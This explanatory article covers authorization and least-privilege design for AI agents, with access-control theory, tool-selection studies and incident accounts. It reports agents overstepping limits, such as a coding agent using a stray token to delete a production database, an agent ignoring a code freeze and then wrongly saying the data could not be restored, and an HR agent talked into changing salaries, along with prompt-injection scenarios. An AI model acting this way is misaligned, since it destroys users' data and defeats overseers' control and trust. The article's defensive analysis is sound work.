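# Authorization and least-privilege permissions for AI agents in production systems

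## What does it mean to authorize an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Authorizing an agent means deciding what it may do in the systems it can reach, including which records it may read or change, on whose behalf, and under what conditions. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called access control, for people and ordinary programs since the era of shared mainframes. Most of their terms also apply to agents, though some of their assumptions fit agents poorly.

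The model in an agent only produces text, so it relies on the program around it to act. A developer first gives the model descriptions of the available tools. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) counts both reads and writes as tool calls, because both need permission even though their consequences differ.

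Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that services use to publish tools for agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something outside the model, such as those that edit files or send emails, rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Agents increasingly make such changes in production systems, the live systems on which real users, money or records depend. Agents have already deleted production databases, including one at the software company PocketOS.

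A fictional billing agent can illustrate the terms. It works for a company that sells a regulated service, and it has four jobs. It resolves customers' billing tickets, writes refunds to a PostgreSQL database, files a monthly report with the regulator, and adds or removes staff from the access groups that determine who can open which internal systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Three of the billing agent's four jobs plainly go against that advice.

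### Identity, permission and consent

A principal is a person, agent or service whose identity and authority a system can recognise and limit. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal "the unit of accountability" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. One refund can involve several principals: the customer who wrote the ticket, the manager who runs the billing desk, the agent, and the account the agent uses to log in to the database. That account is usually a service account, an identity that an administrator creates for a program rather than a person.

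A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as a password or a key. Agents often hold tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a person's password. Under OAuth, the standard set out in the IETF's draft *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the range of things it allows its holder to do. In the draft's example, a person lets a printing service fetch photographs from a photo-sharing site, and the service receives a token for that purpose without ever seeing the password. MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorize agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "billing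 clerk", that an administrator can assign together.

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization determines what that principal may do. When the database accepts the billing agent's password, it authenticates the service account, but whether the agent may issue a particular refund to a particular customer is still undecided. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

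Authorization involves permissions, grants and approvals, which people tend to confuse. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource or class of resources, such as inserting rows into the refunds table. A grant is a decision to give an agent specific permissions for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. For example, the finance director might decide that the billing agent may insert refunds up to a set amount, for customers with an open ticket, until the end of the year. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one particular action, as when a supervisor looks at a single large refund and clicks yes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, makes much the same distinctions, except that it also uses "approval" when someone's confirmation widens a grant. It seems cleaner to call that a new grant, since it outlasts the action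 that prompted it. The survey adds that an agent's list of tools shows what it can invoke but isn't evidence that anyone decided it should, a distinction that is easy to miss in practice.

### Two rules from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection into a computer system, and two of them recur in nearly everything written since about agents. One is least privilege, the rule that a program or user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason for the rule is that it limits the damage when mistakes happen. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because only a few programs could have misused any given privilege.

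Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a company's support agent gets broad access at start-up and afterwards relies on stored decisions. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses can then call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

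Organisations have followed least privilege less closely in their systems than in their policy documents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. One reason is that companies settled for assigning permissions by role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, 2026). The excess also rarely causes visible trouble, since the people who hold it leave most of it unused. It is riskier in the hands of an agent that tries whatever tool might finish the job than in those of a clerk who has no reason to open the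 payroll tables.

### The confused deputy

A program can have exactly the intended permissions, pass every check, and still do something that nobody with authority asked for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, and one user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

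The operating system checked the compiler's authority to write to the file, but the authority that mattered was the user's. In Hardy's account, the compiler acted on authority from two parties and could not indicate whose it was using for which file. Least privilege would have helped only in part. If the staff had allowed the compiler to write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but the same trick would have destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns readers who attempt a simpler fix to remember that file. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, and so cannot trick it into overwriting the file.

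The problem recurs in agents and is harder to fix there, because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. An attacker can plant instructions in a document or an email that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. On this view, developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but may never remove the flaw, because nothing inside the model separates data from commands.

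The attacker does not need hidden text either. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software patches has write access across a company's machines. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A customer of the fictional company could try the same with a ticket that asks for a refund and for a friend to be added to the finance group. The billing agent can change group membership even though the customer cannot.

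David C relays a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound for a stranger's email but awkward for billing tickets. A customer is allowed to ask for a refund but isn't allowed to write one to the database, so an agent limited to the customer's privileges could only pass the request along. Issuing the refund requires authority from the company, and the system has to tie that authority to that particular refund.

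### Why a goal does not fix the permissions

A reviewer can read the code of an ordinary program, such as a refund script, list the tables it touches and request permissions for only those tables. For Zhou and Zhang, the central difference between conventional systems and agents is that a conventional system's calls are written in its code, whereas an agent assembles its sequence of calls at run time, based on a goal in ordinary language and whatever it finds along the way.

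Suppose a billing agent has to refund a duplicate charge on one invoice. It could call the billing application's refund function, which compares the amount with the invoice and logs the change. For this, it needs permission to run only that function. It could also change the ledger directly with SQL (the language of database commands), but then it needs permission to update the ledger table, quite possibly for every customer in it. Both methods refund the same amount, so an administrator can't tell from the goal alone which permission to issue.

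Zhou and Zhang put the point in symbols. Let $g$ be the goal and $\Pi_q(g)$ the set of plans that reach it to an acceptable standard $q$. Let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that a plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should then look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

The permissions an agent needs depend directly on its plan, and on its goal only through the plans that would achieve it. If the plan is needlessly intrusive, an administrator can limit the agent to exactly the permissions the plan requires and still give it far too much access. There also isn't always a smallest set of permissions for a goal. One plan may read sensitive records locally while another sends less sensitive ones to an outside analysis service, and which plan exposes more depends on which kind of exposure the organisation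 most wants to avoid.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents choose between ordinary and more powerful tools in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has three tools of each kind, and any of the six could finish the task. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its validation, notifications and audit log. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to alter every corporate directory at once. The study counts how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the three with the lowest rates did so in fewer than 10%.

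The problem got worse when the researchers made each ordinary tool return a temporary error on first use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and tested a mild remedy: labelling each tool with its privilege level and telling the model to prefer the lowest. In the most successful case, a large Qwen model, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever escalated early, but under the default instructions it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Both studies used simulated tools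 and models at least a generation behind those of late 2026, so the figures show a tendency but not how often it occurs in live systems. Whatever the exact rates, the agents were free to use every tool in these scenarios. An enforcement point, the component outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call, limits an agent's options, but the agent may still choose badly among them.

It is hard to narrow an agent's permissions because whoever grants them doesn't yet know all the tasks it will be given. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant that a user asks to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can make changes, across every repository the user can access. A read-only token for that one repository would fit the task exactly, but it wouldn't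 let the assistant handle the user's next request, to repair a failing build. Whoever issues the token has to guess what tasks will come up, and broad permissions are the safer choice for getting the work done. What such an agent can do under its own identity (its effective permissions), or with any other credentials it comes across (its reachable authority), may have little to do with its current task.

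One question Booth and colleagues put to industry is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for permissions that follow the current task and change as it evolves, but leaves open who or what adjusts them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can work out an agent's permissions when the task is assigned, because the task arrives as machine-readable text. No administrator could do this for a person. Zhou and Zhang give a reason for doubt, which is that the plan is often incomplete at that point. The agent may need to look at some records before it can tell which others it needs. They suggest authorizing in stages, where the agent first gets a limited right to explore, then finds a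 plan that fits the existing grant if it can, and separately requests anything beyond it.

Even permissions that fit an agent's task well can together allow more than each does alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to give someone else that access, and that a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time will miss the chain. Someone checking the billing agent's database permissions would find nothing about salaries. But if the agent can add a colleague to the payroll group, that colleague can read every salary in the company.

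## How do assumed limits on an agent fail?

People who deploy an agent usually have limits in mind for it. For example, they may expect it to stay in the test environment, or to answer questions about pay without being able to change anyone's salary. A database or platform enforces some of these limits by refusing forbidden commands. Others exist only in the agent's instructions or in someone's idea of how the system works, and nobody notices that they aren't enforced until an agent tries a forbidden command and it succeeds. This happened in four cases from 2025 and 2026. Three damaged live systems, and the fourth was a company's own security test.

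### PocketOS and the token for managing domains

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an angry and detailed account the day after the deletion, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

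According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database on Railway. To do that it needed a Railway token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the platform. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

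Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service, and assumed it could do nothing else. But the token allowed every operation in the account, including deleting production volumes. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known this.

The backups seemed to have been deleted too. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

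On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had restored the database, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also stores "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has asked for them. The agent's request had gone to an older part of the API, which removed the volume's entry along with everything attached to it. The backups therefore looked unavailable in the dashboard, which for a rental company that Saturday had the same effect as losing them. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore the data.

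Crane and Railway disagree most about the tokens. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root" (root is the account that can do anything on a computer), and that users can't restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything in every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or one environment within it. The fourth level, OAuth, is for outside applications. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" gave PocketOS more access than it needed.

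If that list is right, Crane was wrong to say that narrower tokens did not exist. But apart from OAuth, the levels limit only where a token works, so a token that can manage domains in an environment can also delete volumes there. By Abdelwahab's description, a project token confined to the production environment, presumably where the customers' domains were, would still have let the agent delete the same production volume. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have managed the production domains. Crane's main complaint, that a token for domain work should not be able to destroy data, therefore still holds.

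The boundary between staging and production failed for a related reason. Railway lets customers keep environments apart so that, in Abdelwahab's words, "an action in one doesn't reach into another". This holds for someone who has access to only one environment, but an account token works in all of them. Once the agent had the token, its assignment to a staging task did not limit what it could delete.

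An auditor who reviewed only the permissions that PocketOS assigned to the agent would have missed all this, because the token belonged to another job and was in a file the agent could read. The token was part of the agent's reachable authority but not of its effective permissions. It would have let the agent bypass any limits PocketOS set on the agent's own permissions.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but its API deleted immediately. Railway soon added the same delay to the API, and backup deletions now wait 48 hours too. With that delay, the weekend's incident would have been only an annoyance for PocketOS. But the delay doesn't narrow the token's permissions. An agent that finds an account token can still read or alter whatever else is in the account, and restoring a volume doesn't undo a disclosure. For the tokens themselves,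 Abdelwahab promises only to review how the product explains their levels.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server for agents. The user signs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects that the agent may reach, without leaving a token on the disk. The agent at PocketOS did its damage by bypassing the tools that Railway had designed with safeguards and calling the API directly. The MCP server doesn't block that route while an old token remains in a file, so the token has to be removed too. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

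### Amazon's Kiro and the engineer's role

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in December 2025 that the company and the Financial Times explain very differently. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. According to that account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

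In an unusually sharp published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and described this as an access control problem rather than an AI autonomy problem.

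The two accounts are mostly compatible. The newspaper's sources say Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which Amazon doesn't dispute in its reply, and Amazon describes the permissions that let the deletion through. The outage required both. Kiro's command would have failed under a narrower role. If Kiro had chosen a less drastic plan, the broad role would have done no harm that day, just as it presumably had done none before.

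Amazon goes further, telling The Decoder that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. They could have, but they may not have been as likely to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, and a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Yang and colleagues found that some models readily pick needlessly powerful tools, which gives some reason to doubt that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, though they did not test Kiro or compare models with engineers.

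The assumption behind the outage was that an agent can safely use an engineer's role. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated the tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. An engineer's permissions are often broad because training, a sense of what would be embarrassing, and colleagues who have to agree to a change also restrain the engineer. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve changes like these, but the engineers in this case did not need that approval, so Kiro had the engineer's full access without the usual checks.

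Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action. So either someone had configured Kiro to act without asking, or someone approved the deletion. Amazon has not said which. The newspaper's source said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the first possibility better. In either case, the engineer whom the default was supposed to restrain had control over that setting.

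Afterwards AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Decoder rightly says the timing "sits uneasily" with Amazon's talk of user error. If the role was too broad and no rule required a second reviewer, much of the error lay with whoever set up the roles and rules, before the engineer opened Kiro. The new requirement is weaker evidence against the "not AI" half of Amazon's claim, since a missing review would have exposed the system to a careless person too. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't defined a peer or made clear whether the rule covers access by an agent. If it doesn't, a colleague could approve an engineer's access in the morning, and an agent could use it that afternoon to delete something without anyone reviewing the deletion.

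Amazon and the newspaper contradict each other about a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had taken place in another part of Amazon, so the dispute seems to be only about where it happened.

The argument resumed in March, after further outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Again, Amazon's explanation addresses what its systems allowed but not what prompted the change.

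### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system was to change, but the agent deleted the live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Beatrice Nolan's report for Fortune.

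Large software companies often enforce a code freeze by disabling the system that puts changes into production, so a programmer who forgets about the freeze gets an error message. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. No rule in the database enforced it, so the database accepted the agent's commands as usual. Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders". That is a fair question for a vendor, but the authorization problem was relying on an order alone to protect the data.

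Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described a different failure in the same incident. An agent working in development had deleted data from production, which Masad called unacceptable and something that "should never be possible". The agent could do this, evidently, because the development side had access to the production database. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a planning mode in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking the code.

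Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data even from an agent that disregarded every instruction, provided the agent had no other way into production. A planning mode would be closer to the freeze Lemkin thought he had if Replit enforces it by withholding the tools that make changes. If the mode only adds a line to the model's instructions, the agent can disregard it just as it could the original freeze. Crane cites a case from December 2025, when a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user agrees to more. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

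### ServiceNow's HR agent

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle internal requests. In 2025 its security team tested an agent built for routine personnel questions and talked it into changing employees' salaries. Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in an interview with Analytics India Magazine. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) summarises what he revealed. This second-hand account doesn't include the wording that worked on the agent, the number of attempts, or whether the salaries belonged to real people.

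The agent could make the change because it had access to a function that could write to the compensation database. Its designers did not intend it to use that function, but nothing stopped it. If the agent had held only read access, the database would have rejected the change, because the testers could influence what the agent tried to do but not what the system allowed. Cross's statement that an agent with read access to salary records "can be manipulated into writing them" is therefore wrong as it stands.

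This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, this time in a personnel department. The agents at PocketOS and Replit went wrong in the course of their own work, but this one went wrong because someone was trying to make it. A company that has watched its agent behave sensibly for a year has learned something about the risk of the agent's own mistakes, but very little about the risk of deliberate manipulation.

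Cross reports no specific repair to the agent. Casey recommends some general precautions: keeping an inventory of what each agent can reach, giving agents that answer leave questions no write access to pay records, putting changes to an agent's tools and instructions through the same testing and sign-off as changes to production software, and sending high-risk actions to a person first. ServiceNow also sells AI Control Tower, a product that records what agents do. An executive named Grady told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the company's model separates agents that a person directs from fully autonomous ones. None of this shows whether the HR agent lost its write access, though it probably did.

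### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

In two of these incidents, the agent wrote a confession that got a lot of attention. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Replit's agent wrote of "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

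When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the language model produces an answer by continuing the text it has been given. That text usually includes the commands the agent ran, as well as the earlier conversation, so the answer can be accurate about those. But the text doesn't include a record of the computation that led the model to choose one command over another. The answer will tend to be an apology with reasons, and the reasons may be only what a person in that position would plausibly say. The apology is likely to include the word "panicked" whether or not anything in the model resembled panic.

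The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version of the database would not work. Lemkin then restored the data by hand. He later told Fortune that with more experience of such tools, he would have known to challenge the agent's statements.

The rule that the agent quoted against itself in the PocketOS confession forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so a strict reader could say that the agent didn't break this rule. The agent glossed over this in the confession by reasoning that deleting a database is far worse than anything git can do. That is true, but it is also the reasoning one would expect in an apology. Crane treats the confession as proof that the safeguards failed, which the missing database had already proved.

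Logs of the files the agent opened, the request it sent and the token it used are better evidence, because they can show what happened and what made it possible. They may not show why the model chose to delete a volume, but the repairs don't depend on knowing that. Railway could delay deletions and Replit could separate its databases without an explanation of the model's behavior.

### Four assumptions that recur

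In each of these cases, the credential allowed far more than anyone had in mind, and nobody broke through an access control. Abdelwahab remarks that the request at PocketOS "was authenticated, and our API honored it", just as it would have accepted one from a deployment script. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access may have held throughout, but the checks compared each request with what the credential allowed.

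| Assumption | Where it failed | What would have made it true |
|---|---|---|
| A token can do only the job someone created it for | PocketOS | Railway issues tokens that can change domains and do nothing else, and PocketOS uses one |
| Staging or development is separate from production | PocketOS, Replit | No credential within the agent's reach works in production |
| An instruction, or a designer's intention, is a boundary | PocketOS, Replit, ServiceNow | A component outside the model refuses the call |
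| An agent can safely use an engineer's role | AWS | The role covers only what the company would let the agent do unwatched |

All four assumptions are easy to make because ordinary use never contradicts them. Crane's token added and removed domains as expected, and nobody at PocketOS had any reason to try deleting a volume with it. People also read names like "staging" or "freeze" as descriptions of what can happen, but the database does not check these labels before accepting a command.

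People and scripts can make the same mistakes, as Amazon insisted, but Abdelwahab gives a reason why agents make them more often. A person who types a deletion command knows why, and usually knows that the business depends on production, even when the API treats it the same as staging. An agent works from an interpretation of its task, makes many more attempts, and tends to carry on after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. Railway had an interest in making this argument that week, because it shifts some of the blame from its API to the agent. But the argument fits the PocketOS case, where the obstacle was a mismatched credential and a developer would most likely have asked a colleague for the right one.

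The fictional billing agent could fail in each of these ways. Its database password may be called "the refunds login" but allow changes to every table. Developers may test a new version of the agent on a copy of the database but give the test machine the real login for the regulator's filing site, because the site has no test version. A practice report would then reach the regulator as a genuine one. The agent's instructions may forbid it to add anyone to the finance group, while its account still has permission to do so. And if the agent runs under the billing manager's account, it can probably approve write-offs and read complaints about staff, which nobody thought about because the manager has always had that access.

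Borrowed accounts like this seem to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* reports that most AI agents inherit existing permissions and have no identity of their own, and that this makes it hard to attribute actions clearly. If the billing agent and the billing manager share an account, the database log will show the same name for both.

### How common is overreach?

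Four well-publicised incidents can't show how often agents act in ways nobody intended. The most widely cited figure comes from *Agents Without Guardrails*, a 2026 report by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), in which 65% of organisations reported that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. TechInformed breaks this down into 29% that reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% that reported a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

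EMA prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the survey covered 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 91% worked in technology functions and 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America. About half came from organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, the smallest size band in the survey.

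If those 202 people were a random sample, the true figure would probably be within about seven percentage points of 65%. But survey firms seldom get random samples of security executives, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer questions about them. The company that commissioned the survey also profits from a high number. The result is still worth considering, but these problems are a reason to check what the question asked.

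The question covered both agents that got past a control meant to stop them and agents that did something the system permitted but nobody intended, as in all four incidents above. These problems need different remedies, but the 65% figure doesn't show how many organisations had each. The report also doesn't sort the effects by type or severity, so the 29% could include both a lost database and an afternoon of cleanup. "Near miss" is even less precise, since one manager might count an agent that asked for permission to do something foolish, while another would regard that as the system working properly.

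Other answers in the survey suggest that some organisations missed incidents. About 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Such an organisation can truthfully say it knows of no overreach even if some occurred. Seven of the 202 said they most often first heard about overreach from a customer or partner. The survey's estimate could therefore be too high because of who answered and what they counted, or too low because of incidents they never saw, and the survey does not show which error is larger.

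The survey is more useful on the gap between belief and practice, since people can report their own beliefs and policies more reliably than events they may not have noticed. Among respondents, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% said that new agents received just the access required for their task, and 38% gave them broad standing access with periodic reviews. By subtraction, at least 61% were confident but didn't start their agents on least privilege, and at least 59% were confident but had seen an agent overreach or nearly do so. Some of the latter group may have tightened access after the incident, but it is hard to believe that all of them had. The report's author, Christopher Steffen, told Infosecurity Magazine that the gap "is between what's written down and what's enforced", which also describes the problem with Lemkin's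 code freeze.

Some of the figures changed meaning in the publicity. Cequence's release states that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned". According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of the pilots that never reached production; 19% said they had paused them, and 12% said they had discontinued or abandoned them. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, not of pilots, and it concerns only pilots that never reached production.

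Another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity, a security company that sells a platform for governing AI agents, commissioned it. The two results are close enough to suggest that many organisations with agents have had this kind of problem, though the two surveys had similar respondents and sponsors.

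The two surveys agree less on identity. The Cloud Security Alliance found that most agents lack identities of their own, whereas 54.5% of EMA's respondents said they required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, and only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials. The surveys may have reached different kinds of respondents, or some of EMA's may have described their policy rather than what they actually do. A questionnaire can't settle this, because respondents may hold the same mistaken belief about tokens that Crane did. Neither survey can give a rate of overreach per agent or per thousand tool calls, because that would require logs that nearly half of EMA's respondents could not easily produce.

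## How can you map what an agent can actually do?

Most of the security leaders in EMA's survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. A company can check this belief, because the systems that enforce permissions can usually list them. It first has to list its agents and, for each one, the agent's identities, tools and any other credentials it could obtain. It then works out what the agent's roles and groups allow, traces how the agent could indirectly get another system to act, and compares the result with the logs and the agent's task.

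### Needed, granted, used and reachable

The comparison involves four sets of permissions:

- $N$ (needed) is everything the agent's task requires, including the parts that come up once a year.
- $G$ (granted) is the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything its assigned identity can do through its roles and groups.
- $U$ (used) is what the agent did over some period, according to the logs.
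- $R$ (reachable) is $G$ plus whatever the agent could do with other credentials or systems within its reach.

$G$ is a subset of $R$ by definition, but the other sets can overlap in any way. For example, an agent may lack permissions it needs or use ones it doesn't need.

Consider only which database tables the billing agent can write to, and ignore its power to edit access groups, which could give it far more. Its login can write to 40 tables. Over the past 90 days it wrote to three of them, which hold refunds, customer credits and ticket notes. It needs a fourth, because every December it writes the year's refund totals to a table that the accountants use. So $|G| = 40$, $|U| = 3$ and $|N| = 4$, and the excess is

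$$|G \setminus N| = 40 - 4 = 36.$$

An administrator who had only the logs would count 37 unused tables and revoke access to all of them, and the agent would keep working normally until the year-end job failed.

After a data migration, a contractor might leave the migration service's token in a file on the agent's server. If that service can write to the same 40 billing tables and to 25 payroll tables, $R$ grows from 40 to 65, while $G$ stays at 40 because nobody assigned the token to the agent. If the administrator then limits the agent's login to the four tables it needs, $G$ falls to 4, but $R$ stays at 65 because the token still covers every table the login lost.

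| Difference | Billing agent | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $G \setminus N$ | 36 billing tables | Access that an administrator can revoke without harming the task |
| $R \setminus G$ | 25 payroll tables | Authority that a review of the agent's own account would miss |
| $N \setminus U$ | 1 year-end table | A rare need that the logs don't show |

It is safer to remove stray credentials before narrowing the agent's own permissions. An agent that can no longer write to the year-end table may look for another way to finish the job, and the stray token would give it one. The agent at PocketOS looked for a workaround when its credentials didn't match.

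### Listing agents, identities and tools

The list of agents should include software that nobody in the company calls an agent, such as an assistant that a vendor enabled in the ticketing system or a coding tool on a developer's laptop that connects to the billing database.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of the company's guidance on building agents, distinguishes four identities that one agent can have: a directory entry that identifies it, a role it runs under when it calls cloud services, temporary credentials for a single call, and, if it acts for a user, that user's identity. The role matters most for the map because it sets the outer limit on what the agent can do in AWS. The temporary credentials and the user's identity narrow that limit only where some system checks them.

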